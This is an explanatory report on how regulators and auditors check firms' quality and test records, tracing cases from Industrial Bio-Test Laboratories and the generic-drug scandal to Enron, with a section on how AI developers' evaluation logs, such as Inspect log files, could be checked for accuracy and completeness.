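# How regulators verify a firm's internal quality records, and how AI developers' evaluation logs could be checked

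## What a quality record is and how an outsider checks one

A quality record is a document or data file that a firm keeps to show that it did a test, an inspection or a correction, and what it found. Makers of medicines, aircraft parts, reactors and medical devices keep such records, partly for their own engineers and partly because the law requires it. Regulators depend on these records because an inspector usually arrives long after the work, stays briefly, and has to judge from the files whether the firm did what it claims. Companies that build AI models now keep similar records of how they tested a model and how it performed.

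### One failed test and the records it leaves

A hypothetical firm makes steel valves for gas pipelines. On 3 March a technician bolts valve 0417 to a test bench, fills it with water, raises the pressure to 150 bar and waits thirty minutes. In the eleventh minute the pressure drops to 132 bar and water runs out beside the seal. The technician marks the valve as failed. An engineer saws it open, finds that the groove for the seal is 0.3 millimetres too shallow, and traces the fault to a worn cutting tool. The firm had been changing that tool every 1,000 valves and now changes it every 400. Over the summer it tests the next 200 valves, none leaks, and the quality manager closes the file.

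The new tool schedule is a corrective action, which is a documented step to remove the cause of a failure so that it does not recur. Scrapping valve 0417 would not be a corrective action, because it would leave the worn tool in the machine. The summer tests are an effectiveness check, a later test of whether a corrective action worked.

Every step produces documents or data, but only some of these are original records. An original record is the first recording of an observation, with the data needed to reconstruct that observation. Reports and summaries derive from original records.

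| Step | Original records | What the firm derives from them |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure test | Pressure file from the gauge, technician's test sheet, gauge calibration certificate | Failure report |
| Search for the cause | Groove measurements, photographs of the sawn valve | Investigation report that names the worn tool |
| Corrective action | Dated tool-change entries at the machine | Corrective-action form |
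| Effectiveness check | Pressure files from the summer tests | One line in the quarterly report: 200 valves tested, 0 failed |

The calibration certificate belongs with the original records because a pressure reading is of little use if the gauge was inaccurate. For railway tank cars, a US federal regulation requires testers to show before the test that the gauge is accurate to within 1 percent.

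Actual rules on pressure tests require much the same information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 192.517 Records* (2011) requires gas-pipeline operators to keep certain test records for the useful life of the pipeline. Each record must name the operator, the employee responsible and any outside test company. It must also state the test medium, pressure and duration, include the pressure charts or other readings, and note any leaks and failures and what became of them. FindLaw's *§ 49.192.517 Records*, a copy from January 2025, lists the same items. For pipelines that carry liquids, FindLaw's *§ 49.195.310 Records* also requires the operator to explain every break in the pressure curve, including test failures.

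The law also covers the later steps. FindLaw's *§ 49.180.517 Reporting and record retention requirements* requires a tank-car report to describe each defect and the method of repair, and to include the inspector's name and signature. After a gas-pipeline failure, § 192.617 in the eCFR requires the operator to look for the causes, send the failed part to a laboratory where appropriate, and add the lessons to its manuals and training.

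### From the claim back, and from the original forward

The quarterly report contains the line "200 valves tested, 0 failed". An outsider could suspect that some of the 200 valves leaked, or that the firm ran more tests than it listed.

The outsider checks whether the claim is true by tracing it back to the original record. They pick valve 0533 from the report, ask for its pressure file, and see whether the pressure stayed at 150 bar for the full thirty minutes. They then check whether the firm left anything out by working in the other direction, picking a pressure file on the test bench's computer and looking for the matching entry in the report.

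The bench computer holds 212 files for the summer, and twelve have no entry. A burst hose or a trainee practising may explain them. It is also possible that twelve valves leaked, a technician fitted new seals and retested them until they held, and the firm entered only the passes. In that case all 200 entries are accurate, and an outsider who worked only backwards from the report could find a genuine chart behind each one without learning of the failures.

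The twelve files cast doubt on whether the records are complete, meaning that they cover everything that happened, including failed, repeated and abandoned tests. Government auditors treat completeness as a separate question. *Assessing Data Reliability*, a 2019 guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines reliable data as accurate, complete and applicable to the audit's purpose. GAO has auditors trace from source documents to the database when they worry that cases were never entered, and from the database back to source documents when they worry about wrong or ineligible entries. Financial auditors make the same distinction under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), where "existence or occurrence" means that recorded transactions took place and "completeness" means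 that the accounts include all the transactions that belong in them.

Records can have one quality without the other, so auditors report accuracy and completeness separately. When GAO audited federal spending data for the last quarter of fiscal year 2018, it measured accuracy by comparing a sample of entries with agencies' source records. It assessed completeness by counting what was missing, which checking existing entries could not have revealed. It found that 11 agencies had submitted no data and that awards for 39 assistance programmes were missing, down from 160 programmes in an earlier quarter.

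### Why a sample depends on its list

Few inspectors have time to read every file, so they draw a sample from a population list, which should cover every record in question. If 212 tests took place but the firm's list contains only 200, the missing twelve cannot be selected, even if the sample is larger or perfectly random.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US listed companies, states that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor looking for sales that a company made but never recorded would sample shipping documents.

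The source an inspector needs depends on the suspected problem. The foundry's delivery notes give the number of castings that reached the valve maker, so they would reveal missing valves. To detect repeated tests, the inspector needs a count of tests, such as one from a cycle counter on the bench, because a valve that leaked on Monday and passed on Tuesday is still one casting. GAO suggests simpler checks, such as comparing the number of records with the agency's own totals and looking for duplicate identifiers or dates in an impossible order.

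Sometimes the list is sound but the file behind an entry is missing. Suppose the inspector asks for 20 pressure files and the firm can produce only 18. PCAOB has the auditor consider whether the overall conclusion would change if the missing items were bad. If it would, the auditor should look for other evidence; otherwise the auditor need not pursue them. Either way, the auditor has to consider why the files are missing, since the reason may reflect on the managers' honesty. When auditors lack access to the source, or someone has deleted the original files, GAO also lets them reach a verdict between good and bad, that the data are "of undetermined reliability".

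At a public briefing in April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), said that its medical-device investigators choose records by product risk and their own experience, without a statistical sampling plan. This makes sense when the aim is to find problems, but it doesn't show how common those problems are. The PCAOB holds that auditors cannot project results from hand-picked items to the whole population. An inspector who finds problems in two of the five most worrying valve files has learned something important about those valves, but cannot use that result to estimate the firm's error rate.

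### Four kinds of check

An outsider can read the firm's procedures, read its summaries, read its original records, or repeat the test. Each option tends to be more expensive and more intrusive than the one before it.

The valve maker's procedures set the pressure, the waiting time and the rule for logging failures. Reading them exposes bad design. If they allow a technician to fit a new seal and test again without an entry, the inspector knows that the failure log is incomplete before opening it. But the inspector cannot learn from the procedures whether anybody follows them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers got in through them. The paper also describes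 a useful review of documents alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to a dangerous level of ability. METR read documents about the method and sent back recommendations, which can improve a test, but it did not test the model itself, so its review could not confirm the result.

Summaries include the quarterly report, the corrective-action form and, in effect, whatever staff tell the inspector. The inspector can use them to find contradictions by redoing the sums, noticing that the manager closed a file before the effectiveness check took place, or seeing the same cause recur three quarters in a row. But the firm chose what went into them, so a summary may be consistent because it is true or because someone wrote it carefully. The PCAOB does not accept answers from company staff,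 on their own, as enough evidence that a control works.

Original records let an inspector disagree with the firm's reading of its own data. In the valve example, the firm now changes the cutting tool after every 400 valves, but its effectiveness check covered only 200. If those 200 came straight after a tool change, every groove was cut with a fairly fresh tool, and the firm never tested the worn-tool condition that caused the leak. A summary would not show whether this happened, but an inspector could quickly find out from the tool-change entries at the machine.

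But the reliability of an original depends on its custody, meaning who holds it, who could have altered it, and the documented history of both. The technician can open the computer that holds the pressure files, whereas an outside laboratory issued the calibration certificate and can confirm it. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and original documents above copies and scans. It expects auditors to investigate further when something looks wrong, but not to be experts in spotting forgeries. Software can automatically record changes to electronic files, which helps if the people under inspection cannot switch the recording off.

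An inspector can repeat the test without relying on the firm's paperwork, by taking a valve from the store and watching an independent laboratory put it under 150 bar. This can expose a false pass that doesn't show in the records at all. But nobody can retest valve 0417, because the engineer has sawn it in half, and a valve that holds in October may have leaked in March. A repeat also doesn't show how many attempts the firm needed the first time. The inspector can also watch the firm's own technicians at work, but the PCAOB points out that this evidence covers only that moment, and that people may work differently when someone is looking.

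Repeating a test can also be the only remedy for a lost record. The California Public Utilities Commission ordered gas-pipeline operators to replace or pressure-test all lines that had not been tested to modern standards. Applus' *Pressure Testing and Recordkeeping* explains that the industry took this to include lines whose records were too incomplete to prove that a test had happened.

### Who does the checking, and who pays

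The firm comes first. Its technicians write the originals and its quality staff write the summaries, on the firm's payroll.

An internal auditor checks that work from inside the company. The firm chooses and pays this person too, but the auditor reports to the board rather than to the managers under review. Gomez and colleagues write that this arrangement gives the auditor deep access and knowledge of how the firm really operates, but sacrifices some credibility because outsiders may see the company as checking its own work. They add that an auditor who recently helped design a control should not audit it. Some firms hire outside specialists to do part or all of the job.

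A paid third party is an outside company, such as a certification body or an accounting firm. It has a reputation to protect and can compare the many firms it sees. But the firm under review usually selects and pays it, and Gomez and colleagues note a sharper conflict of interest when the same provider also sells consultancy or tools. Regulators accept such work only within limits. The FDA told device makers that an audit by a certification body can inform their internal audits but not replace them, because it serves a different purpose and does not follow the manufacturer's own audit procedure.

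The regulator differs from all of these because the firm can neither choose nor dismiss it. Its money comes from taxes or fees set by law, and its powers come from statute. At a US factory, an FDA investigator hands over a notice of inspection, tours the plant, interviews staff, watches processes and reads documents. Since 2 February 2026, those documents can include the manufacturer's internal-audit reports, which the previous regulation shielded. This lets the regulator see problems the firm has already found, but it may also tempt internal auditors to write less down.

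### The AI equivalent: an evaluation log

A model evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI model a set of tasks under fixed settings, and a person or a program scores what the model does. The evaluation log is the full record of one run. It holds the model version, the task, the settings, the transcript, the score and any changes people made. The transcript is a step-by-step record of what the model received, wrote and did. It corresponds to the valve maker's pressure file, and the average score in a published report corresponds to the line "200 valves tested, 0 failed".

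The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes a free, open-source testing framework called *Inspect*. The institute says that each run writes a log file, by default to a folder in the tester's working directory, so the person who ran the test is the first to hold the record. The file lists each task's input, the model's output, the target answer and the score, along with overall results and any errors. People can change scores afterwards, and the institute has listed a bug fix for edits that blanked out a field and then read back as "UNCHANGED". The log also has a status field, and the institute tells users to confirm that a run succeeded before they analyse it. The unsuccessful runs also matter to an inspector, because an average over the successful runs can be correct while the same folder holds a dozen others that crashed or that somebody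 stopped.

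## The 1970s: invented test results and the duty to keep raw data

Until the mid-1970s, the FDA rarely checked the work behind a laboratory's written report. A company that wanted to sell a new drug had to test it on animals first, and FDA reviewers judged the drug from the reports the company submitted. Sherwin Gardner, then the agency's acting commissioner, testified in March 1977 that the agency had assumed these reports reflected good professional science and, with rare exceptions, had not examined work in progress (U.S. Senate, *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977*, 1977). In the valve example, this would mean reading the quarterly report without opening the pressure files.

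### A laboratory that tested for other companies

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Northbrook, Illinois, tested chemicals on animals for other companies. A client sent a compound and a test plan. IBT gave the compound to the animals, recorded what happened and wrote a report, which the client submitted to a regulator. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies and accounted for 35 to 40 percent of all tests in private US laboratories.

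In 1969 the drug company Syntex hired IBT to feed naproxen, a new arthritis drug, to 160 rats for what became a 22-month study. It was the only long-term study of whether naproxen caused cancer. Robert Hill, Syntex's director of toxicology, visited the laboratory before the work began, and a colleague visited in 1970. The colleague thought the cages could be cleaner, but neither man looked at any raw data.

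IBT's report arrived in November 1971 with so many errors and omissions that Hill marked it up in red and sent it back. He wrote that regulators in four countries would reject it. He later told FDA investigators that the worst gap was the lack of tissue findings for the rats that had died during the study. IBT supplied revised pages in March 1972. Hill thought IBT had done no new laboratory work for them, but he found the new version adequate, and Syntex sent it to the FDA that month. Hill had not kept a copy of the first version because he feared someone would confuse the two. The FDA approved naproxen in March 1976.

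By then the agency had begun to doubt its old assumption. Its inspections of other research firms in 1975 and 1976 had found such poor work that the agency asked federal prosecutors for grand jury investigations in two cases. In June 1976 Adrian Gross, a veterinarian and pathologist on the FDA's scientific investigations staff, went to Northbrook with Manfred Hein, an FDA pharmacologist. They asked IBT for every original record of the naproxen study.

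### Rebuilding one table of the report

Gross and Hein first listed the missing records. The test plan called for about 100 weekly weighings, but IBT could produce sheets for only 32. It had no laboratory records of blood tests or eye examinations, and it could not find a post-mortem sheet for 86 of the 160 rats. IBT's staff told the inspectors that the missing records had probably existed but that a determined search had failed to find them.

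The two men then recalculated the report's average body weights from the surviving sheets. Weight matters because a toxic compound often slows an animal's growth. The figures below, in grams, are for male rats on three weighing dates.

| Group and source | 20 January 1970 | 30 January 1970 | 20 February 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, weighing sheets | 401 | 429 | 474 |
| No drug, report | 321 | 364 | 454 |
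| Highest dose, weighing sheets | 389 | 419 | 476 |
| Highest dose, report | 340 | 367 | 455 |

The two sets should have been identical. On the first date the reported average for undosed males was 80 grams too low, an error of a fifth. The order of the male groups also changed. On the sheets, dosed males weighed 12 grams less than undosed males in January, which could be chance or an early sign of harm, but in the report they weighed 19 grams more. The order of the female groups stayed the same. Nobody could have noticed this from the report, because it gave only averages, without individual weights or any measure of how much they varied. An IBT manager who had approved the report could not remember who had prepared the table.

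Next they followed individual rats from one record to another. Rat 15 was first recorded as dead on 26 October 1970, but it had a live weight recorded on 4 February 1971 and twelve more after that. Rat 34 weighed 390 grams on 5 October, 598 a week later and 403 the week after. Rat 9 survived for 19 months according to the report, but its pathology sheet and the laboratory's running log both put its death before the seventh month. The log also had an entry for rat 360, although the rats in that study were numbered only up to 160. Somebody had changed the number to 160 in a corrected copy and added a question mark.

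Finally, Gross and Hein looked for results in the report that had no original records. The report gave average weights for each of the first weeks of the study, for which IBT could produce no sheets, and urine results at 22 months, for which there were no laboratory notes. According to the log, staff had taken no tissue from rats 22 and 119, yet the report described how their tissue looked under a microscope. The report also did not disclose that more than half of the entries for dead rats carried a code meaning "too badly decomposed".

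Some of this probably came from carelessness. Gross and Hein thought it likely that nobody had marked the rats properly, with ear punches or clipped toes, so rats moved between cages and one rat's weight was recorded as another's. But such mix-ups do not explain why there were urine results with no urine records. The FDA did not need to decide whether anyone had meant to deceive, because the law required it to withdraw approval over any untrue statement of a material fact.

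The comparison also revealed problems quickly. In an August 1976 letter to Syntex, the FDA's drug director, Richard Crout, wrote that half a day of inspection had been enough to see serious deficiencies, although the full analysis took weeks. Gross and Hein judged that the vast majority of the important deficiencies could not have been found from the report alone. This is strong evidence for checking the original records, although it comes from an unusually disorderly laboratory.

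It did not show that naproxen was dangerous. Crout told the senators that the FDA was not alleging that the drug caused cancer, only that the proof of its long-term safety was gone. Using Syntex's reconstruction of the study and a few added assumptions, Gross saw a hint of extra tumours, but it fell short of the usual statistical threshold and the agency did not adopt his view. The drug stayed on sale while the FDA followed the hearing procedure for withdrawing it and a new rat study began, with results due in late 1978. Doubt about safety would have kept naproxen off the market before approval, but once it was approved, the government had to make the case for removing it.

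### From one study to the rest

The FDA now had to find out which other products relied on IBT's studies, but it had no complete list of them. In November 1976 it asked IBT for the names of all its studies. IBT's lawyers answered that the firm could disclose only studies that clients had already submitted to the government, so IBT wrote to its clients one by one. By late February 1977 the FDA had seven letters covering drug studies for some 15 companies, and Gardner complained that he did not know what fraction of the total they represented. The agency's chief counsel told the senators that the FDA lacked the legal power to demand the list. Senator Edward Kennedy offered a subpoena. The FDA gave IBT one more week and warned that it would compel disclosure if the firm did not comply.

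The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, had also relied on IBT. According to the EPA's account of the programme, its reviewers first checked whether the raw data supported each final report, and only then whether the study met the agency's scientific guidelines. If a study failed, the pesticide's maker had to replace it. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (July 1983) reported 801 invalid tests on 140 chemicals. That figure may overstate the number of invented results, because the EPA also treated a study as invalid when the manufacturer had chosen not to audit it or had agreed to replace it without a review.

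In May 1981 a federal grand jury indicted four men, including IBT's founder and former president, Joseph Calandra. The charges centred on a study of TCC, an antibacterial ingredient in deodorant soap. IBT had reported a 24-month test although many of the rats had been in it for far less time, and it had understated how many died. In 1983 a court convicted three of the four, Moreno Keplinger, James Plank and Paul Wright, of fraud. Wright had worked for the chemical company Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, before and after directing IBT's rat studies. Philip Smith, a former laboratory assistant, testified years later that Wright had given him body weights to fill every gap in the records of another Monsanto study, and that he had watched Wright make up the numbers.

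Rosner and Markowitz argue that Monsanto shared the blame, citing FDA findings that the company knew of problems in two IBT studies before it submitted them. Both historians have been expert witnesses against Monsanto, which may have influenced their reading of its motives, but they quote internal documents at length. In one 1975 exchange, a Monsanto manager asked IBT to change "slightly tumorigenic" to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and Calandra agreed. Clients like Monsanto and Syntex could have compared IBT's reports with its notebooks before any regulator did, but they wanted favourable results.

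### The rule of 1978

According to the FDA's own chronology, the agency proposed the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rule in November 1976, published the final version on 22 December 1978 and put it into force in June 1979. The rule, Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers animal and other laboratory safety studies that companies submit in support of drugs, food additives, medical devices and similar products. Many of its provisions address problems that Gross and Hein had encountered.

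The rule's term for original records is raw data. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023) defines it as the worksheets, records, memoranda and notes, or exact copies of them, that result from original observations and are necessary to reconstruct and evaluate the study's report. Even a scrap of paper is raw data if an inspector needs it to rebuild the weight table, and the laboratory has to keep it.

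The FDA (1978) regulation also requires staff to record handwritten data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, to date each entry on the day they make it, and to sign or initial it. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the old value readable, give the reason, and date and sign the change. Suppose a technician writes 598 grams for rat 34 and then sees that the scale showed 398. She draws one line through 598, writes 398 beside it with the words "misread scale", and adds the date and her initials. An inspector can then see both numbers and ask her about the change. At IBT, few entries had a signature or a date, and somebody had struck out the whole record of one rat's death without explanation.

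Each laboratory must have a quality assurance unit, and for any given study its members must be separate from the people who direct and carry out the work. The unit inspects studies while they are under way and checks that the results in the final report reflect the raw data. It then signs a statement for the report that lists the dates of its inspections. The laboratory still pays the unit's members, and FDA inspectors do not routinely read the unit's findings.

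The unit also keeps a master schedule, which lists the test substance, client, start date and current status of every study the laboratory conducts under the rule. IBT had refused to hand over this list. Because the laboratory compiles the schedule itself, an inspector would still want to compare it with an outside source, such as invoices from the firm that supplied the rats.

When a study ends, its raw data, test plan, final report and most specimens go into an archive. FDA's *Storage and retrieval of records and data* (2002) requires the laboratory to put one person in charge of the archive, admit only authorised staff, and index the contents for quick retrieval. A laboratory may use a commercial archive. If the laboratory goes out of business, the material passes to the client.

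The retention periods are short. In the text published by FindLaw (2025), the laboratory must keep the data for at least the shortest of the periods that apply: two years after the FDA approves the product, five years after the client submits the results, or, if nobody submits them, two years after the study ends. Other regulations may require longer. The EPA's parallel rule for industrial chemicals, in the eCFR, generally requires laboratories to keep data for at least ten years after the relevant test requirement takes effect.

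If a laboratory refuses to admit inspectors, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. The company that commissioned the study loses evidence it paid for, so it has a reason to avoid laboratories that might refuse. The company must still submit the results if another rule requires it, which prevents it from using a refusal to hide unfavorable results.

An audit under the rule follows much the same steps that Gross and Hein took. The inspector picks a finished study from the master schedule and takes the test plan, the raw data and the report from the archive. They recompute a table, follow several animals from delivery to the microscope slide, and ask why any changes were made. Because entries now carry initials and dates, the inspector can also check whether the person who signed for a weighing was at work that day.

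Laboratories objected to the draft rule at a public hearing in February 1977, asking whether it should be voluntary, whether it should cover universities, and whether the quality units were worth their cost. A trial run gave them some support. The FDA had scheduled 41 laboratories for inspection, and of the first 12 reports, nine called for no action and three for corrections. Gardner told the senators that commercial testing might not be as bleak as the agency had feared. Twelve reports are too few to show how common invented data was, but they suggest that IBT was not typical. The EPA (1983) adopted similar standards for pesticide and chemical laboratories in November 1983. In 1984 the FDA proposed to lighten its own rule because its inspections had found most toxicology laboratories in compliance. Compliance is easier to establish than whether the rule had reduced fraud, which the inspections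 did not measure.

### The nuclear route to the same duty

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed nuclear reactors, had imposed a duty to keep quality records eight years earlier, and no scandal had prompted it. In 1970 the commission added Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The appendix's eighteen criteria cover the design, purchase, construction, testing and operation of the parts of a plant that prevent accidents or limit their consequences.

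The appendix grew out of quality assurance, a discipline already used in military and space projects, in which people plan and check the work at each stage so that a part will do its job. An emergency cooling pump may sit idle for decades and then have to work the first time. Its owner cannot learn from ordinary use whether the welds are good, and nobody can easily inspect them once the concrete is in place. The owner then has to rely on the record of who made each weld, who inspected it and what they found.

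Criterion XVI, on corrective action, requires the plant's owner to promptly identify and correct failures, malfunctions, defective material and other "conditions adverse to quality". For a significant condition, the owner must also determine the cause, act to "preclude repetition", document the condition, cause and action, and report them to the appropriate managers. In the valve example, the owner would have to trace a significant leak to the worn cutting tool. Criterion XVI does not explicitly require a check that the correction worked, but Criterion XVIII, on audits, calls for follow-up that includes a second audit of deficient areas where needed.

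Criterion XVII requires enough records to provide evidence of the work that affects quality. These include operating logs, inspection, test and audit results, and staff qualifications. An inspection or test record must identify who made it, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable, and what was done about any deficiency. Records must be identifiable and retrievable. Subject to other regulations, the owner decides how long to keep them, where to keep them, and who is responsible for them.

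Good Laboratory Practice is organised around a finished study, so an inspector can check whether the report matches the data. Appendix B focuses on defects and how the firm responded to them, which is why nuclear inspectors later began sampling corrective-action files. It was written with competent people who make mistakes in mind, and it contains no instruction on how to correct a test entry without hiding the original.

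### Originals in the firm's hands

Neither rule requires firms to send their original records to the regulator. Under Good Laboratory Practice, the laboratory, its client or a storage company paid by one of them keeps the originals in an archive. Under Appendix B, the plant's owner or its suppliers keep them. The owner may delegate the quality work to contractors but remains responsible for it.

In the naproxen case, IBT had sent the leftover tissue blocks and slides to its client, Syntex, as its contract required. Gross and Hein obtained a list of them from Syntex in July 1976. An inspector can use such a list to check whether a rat with microscope findings in the report has a matching slide. It helps to have a second party hold the material, even if that party is the client, because a laboratory that wants to change its story then has to account for evidence it no longer controls.

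Inspectors may also arrive too late to check the records against the animals. IBT killed the last rats in its naproxen study in September 1971, and Gross and Hein arrived in June 1976, so they could recompute the averages but not weigh the rats. They detected the invented results partly because the records contradicted one another so badly. A more careful forger could write plausible weights in ink, with initials and dates, and an inspector could reproduce every table in the report from those false weights. Good Laboratory Practice makes this harder because the feed records, weighing sheets, pathologist's notes and records of the quality unit's visits all have to agree, so several people would have to take part or fail to notice. An inspector who visited during a study could count the animals, but the FDA planned to visit each laboratory only about once every two years, so a 22-month study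 could begin and end between visits.

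## 1989 to 2019: penalties for false and destroyed records

The rules of the 1970s required firms to make and keep certain records. When one is missing or wrong, the penalty depends largely on why. Suppose an inspector asks the valve maker for the pressure file of valve 0533. The technician may never have recorded the test, or may have lost the file when the bench computer broke down without a backup. Someone may also have deleted the file to hide it from the inspector, or invented or altered its readings.

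| What happened to the record | What a regulator may conclude | What a US civil court may conclude about an electronic file |
|---|---|---|
| Never made | The firm has not shown that it did the test | The rule on lost files does not apply, because there was no file to lose |
| Lost through carelessness | The firm can no longer prove the result | The loss may have harmed the other side, but the court may not presume that the file was unfavourable |
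| Destroyed on purpose | The firm had something to hide, and prosecutors may need to look at it | The file was unfavourable, if the firm meant to keep it from the other side |
| Invented or altered | The firm's other records may be false too | The file and the witness who produced it may deserve no belief |

Inspectors in many industries have a maxim that undocumented work was not done. The maxim is about proof, since a technician may well have tested a valve and forgotten to save the file. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004), its standard on auditors' records of their work, similarly requires documentation showing that the auditor did the work. An auditor may fill a gap in the file with other persuasive evidence, but an oral explanation alone is not enough.

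US civil courts treat careless firms more gently. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that one side in a lawsuit has lost. Its present version took effect in December 2015, according to Allman's *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (2024). Under the wording quoted in *Rule 37(e) Today* (2016), a judge first asks whether the party should have kept the information for a current or expected lawsuit, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether the information can be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, or tell the jury that it may or must do so. The U.S. District Court for the District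 of Maryland held in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc* (2023) that even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

A customer who sues a firm over a leaking valve may have to prove what someone there intended when a file disappeared. A regulator reviewing a product for approval can avoid that difficulty by requiring the firm to show that its data are reliable. The FDA adopted this approach after a scandal in the generic-drug industry.

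### Brand-name pills in generic capsules

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug. Its maker doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials, but usually has to show that the body absorbs the copy in much the same way. A laboratory gives both versions to volunteers and compares the drug levels in their blood.

Vitarine Pharmaceuticals wanted to sell a generic version of Dyazide, SmithKline's blood-pressure drug. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug*, the company admitted putting the brand-name drug into its own capsules and submitting those for testing. Bolar, another generic maker, also submitted SmithKline's product. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* describes a 1982 letter in which a testing laboratory, PharmaKinetics, questioned what Bolar had sent it. Bolar then supplied tablets that looked legitimate, the testing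 went ahead, and the FDA approved the drug. The agency found the letter years later during its fraud investigation.

The comparison that exposed IBT could have missed a switch like Vitarine's, because a laboratory can keep accurate records of a test on the wrong drug. An investigator would also need to examine the samples, and some companies tampered with those. Pink Sheet's *Bolar, Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted* reports that a PharmaKinetics executive pleaded guilty to letting two Bolar executives switch samples at the laboratory just before FDA investigators visited in June 1989. The next month, an FDA investigator asked another company, Par, for a sample from its absorption test and received one from current production instead, according to Citeline's *PAR's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24*.

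A House subcommittee began investigating the scandal in July 1988. It and the FDA found that four agency employees had accepted illegal payments or gifts from generic-drug companies. By mid-1991 investigators had found false data in applications from eleven companies. Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014) puts the eventual total at 22 convicted companies, 70 convicted individuals and more than $50 million in fines. It also reports that the FDA withdrew hundreds of applications, although there was no apparent threat to public health.

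Every company that had paid off agency employees had also submitted fraudulent applications. When investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, they usually found more in others later. Checking only the suspect application would therefore have missed much of the problem.

### The Application Integrity Policy

FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), now known as the Application Integrity Policy, relied on the agency's power to decide when its scientists would read an application. The FDA could not ban a dishonest drug company, because Congress had not yet given it that power, and it could not fine one without going to court.

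The process starts when the FDA finds a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about a firm's data. The *Application Integrity Policy*, the FDA's 1998 instructions to its staff, defines a pattern as more than one error or act on a subject that matters to the application, while a practice can be a single act. An omission can count as an untrue statement, and a run of errors caused by incompetence or poor procedures can count as a wrongful act. Several companies had asked the FDA to exempt honest mistakes, but it refused, reasoning that careless data can be as unreliable as fraudulent data.

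The agency then writes to the firm and stops reviewing the affected applications. The model letter gives the firm ten days to say what it will do with each application. Companies objected that halting review amounted to a ban without a hearing. The FDA answered that it was only delaying a decision and should not spend its scientists' time on data that might be invented.

The firm must next investigate what happened and how far the problem spread. It must identify everyone who was or may have been involved and remove them from authority over matters the FDA regulates, but it doesn't have to dismiss them. If one laboratory employee falsified data, the firm should also look at that person's supervisor, colleagues and other projects.

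An outside consultant audits the records as part of this inquiry. FDA's *Points to Consider for Internal Reviews and Corrective Action Operating Plans* (1991) suggests checks that do not depend on the test records alone. The consultant compares signatures with time cards and holiday records. Equipment logs and purchase documents show whether a machine existed and could have made the recorded quantity, and suppliers can confirm deliveries. The consultant also asks whether anyone kept private notes, which may contradict the official file.

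Because the firm hires the consultant, the FDA asks to receive the consultant's reports when the firm does and says the firm should not alter even the drafts. One commenter on the policy mentioned a consultant who had missed false statements in generic-drug applications. The agency replied that it would not accept any consultant's findings without investigating further itself.

The firm uses the audit to draw up a corrective action operating plan, with deadlines, the people responsible, an ethics programme and a way to monitor whether the plan works. The chief executive or another top official signs a commitment to carry it out. If an application contained fraudulent data, the firm ordinarily has to submit a new application rather than replace the false pages. The new application has to identify what was false in the old one, and the top official has to certify that the new one is true.

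Finally, the FDA inspects the firm again. The inspection should produce "positive evidence" that the data are reliable, such as effective management controls and documents that corroborate one another. If the inspectors are satisfied, the agency resumes review of all suspended applications together.

This sequence shifts much of the burden of proof to the firm. The FDA has to establish a serious question about the data but doesn't have to prove that each application is false. The firm has to show that its data can be trusted, and it cannot get approval for the suspended products in the meantime. The agency declined to set a timetable for reinspections. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* shows that the medical-device maker Diagnostic Products Corporation was removed after 18 months, while Hill Dermaceuticals stayed on the list from October 2011 to December 2021. A Ranbaxy factory in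 India, added in 2009, was still listed after Hill's removal.

The shift is weaker for products already on the market. To withdraw an approval, the FDA still has to follow the statutory procedure, as it did with naproxen. It may also keep reviewing a suspended firm's application if patients badly need the drug or no other company can supply enough of it. A firm that makes an essential medicine therefore has less to fear from the policy than a firm whose product has many competitors.

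The list has only eleven firms, which could mean that the policy deters fraud or that the FDA seldom uses it. Five of the firms had gone out of business, though the list does not give the reasons. In July 2026, the FDA's website still carried the policy, *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), as final guidance.

### Enron's papers and the twenty-year sentence

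A delayed application matters little to someone trying to destroy evidence. In October 2001 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, began asking the energy company Enron about its accounts. Staff at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, then shredded large quantities of Enron papers and deleted emails. They did so under the auditor's document retention policy, which managers had just urged them to follow.

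In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstruction under a law against corruptly persuading others to withhold or destroy evidence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had given up auditing public companies.

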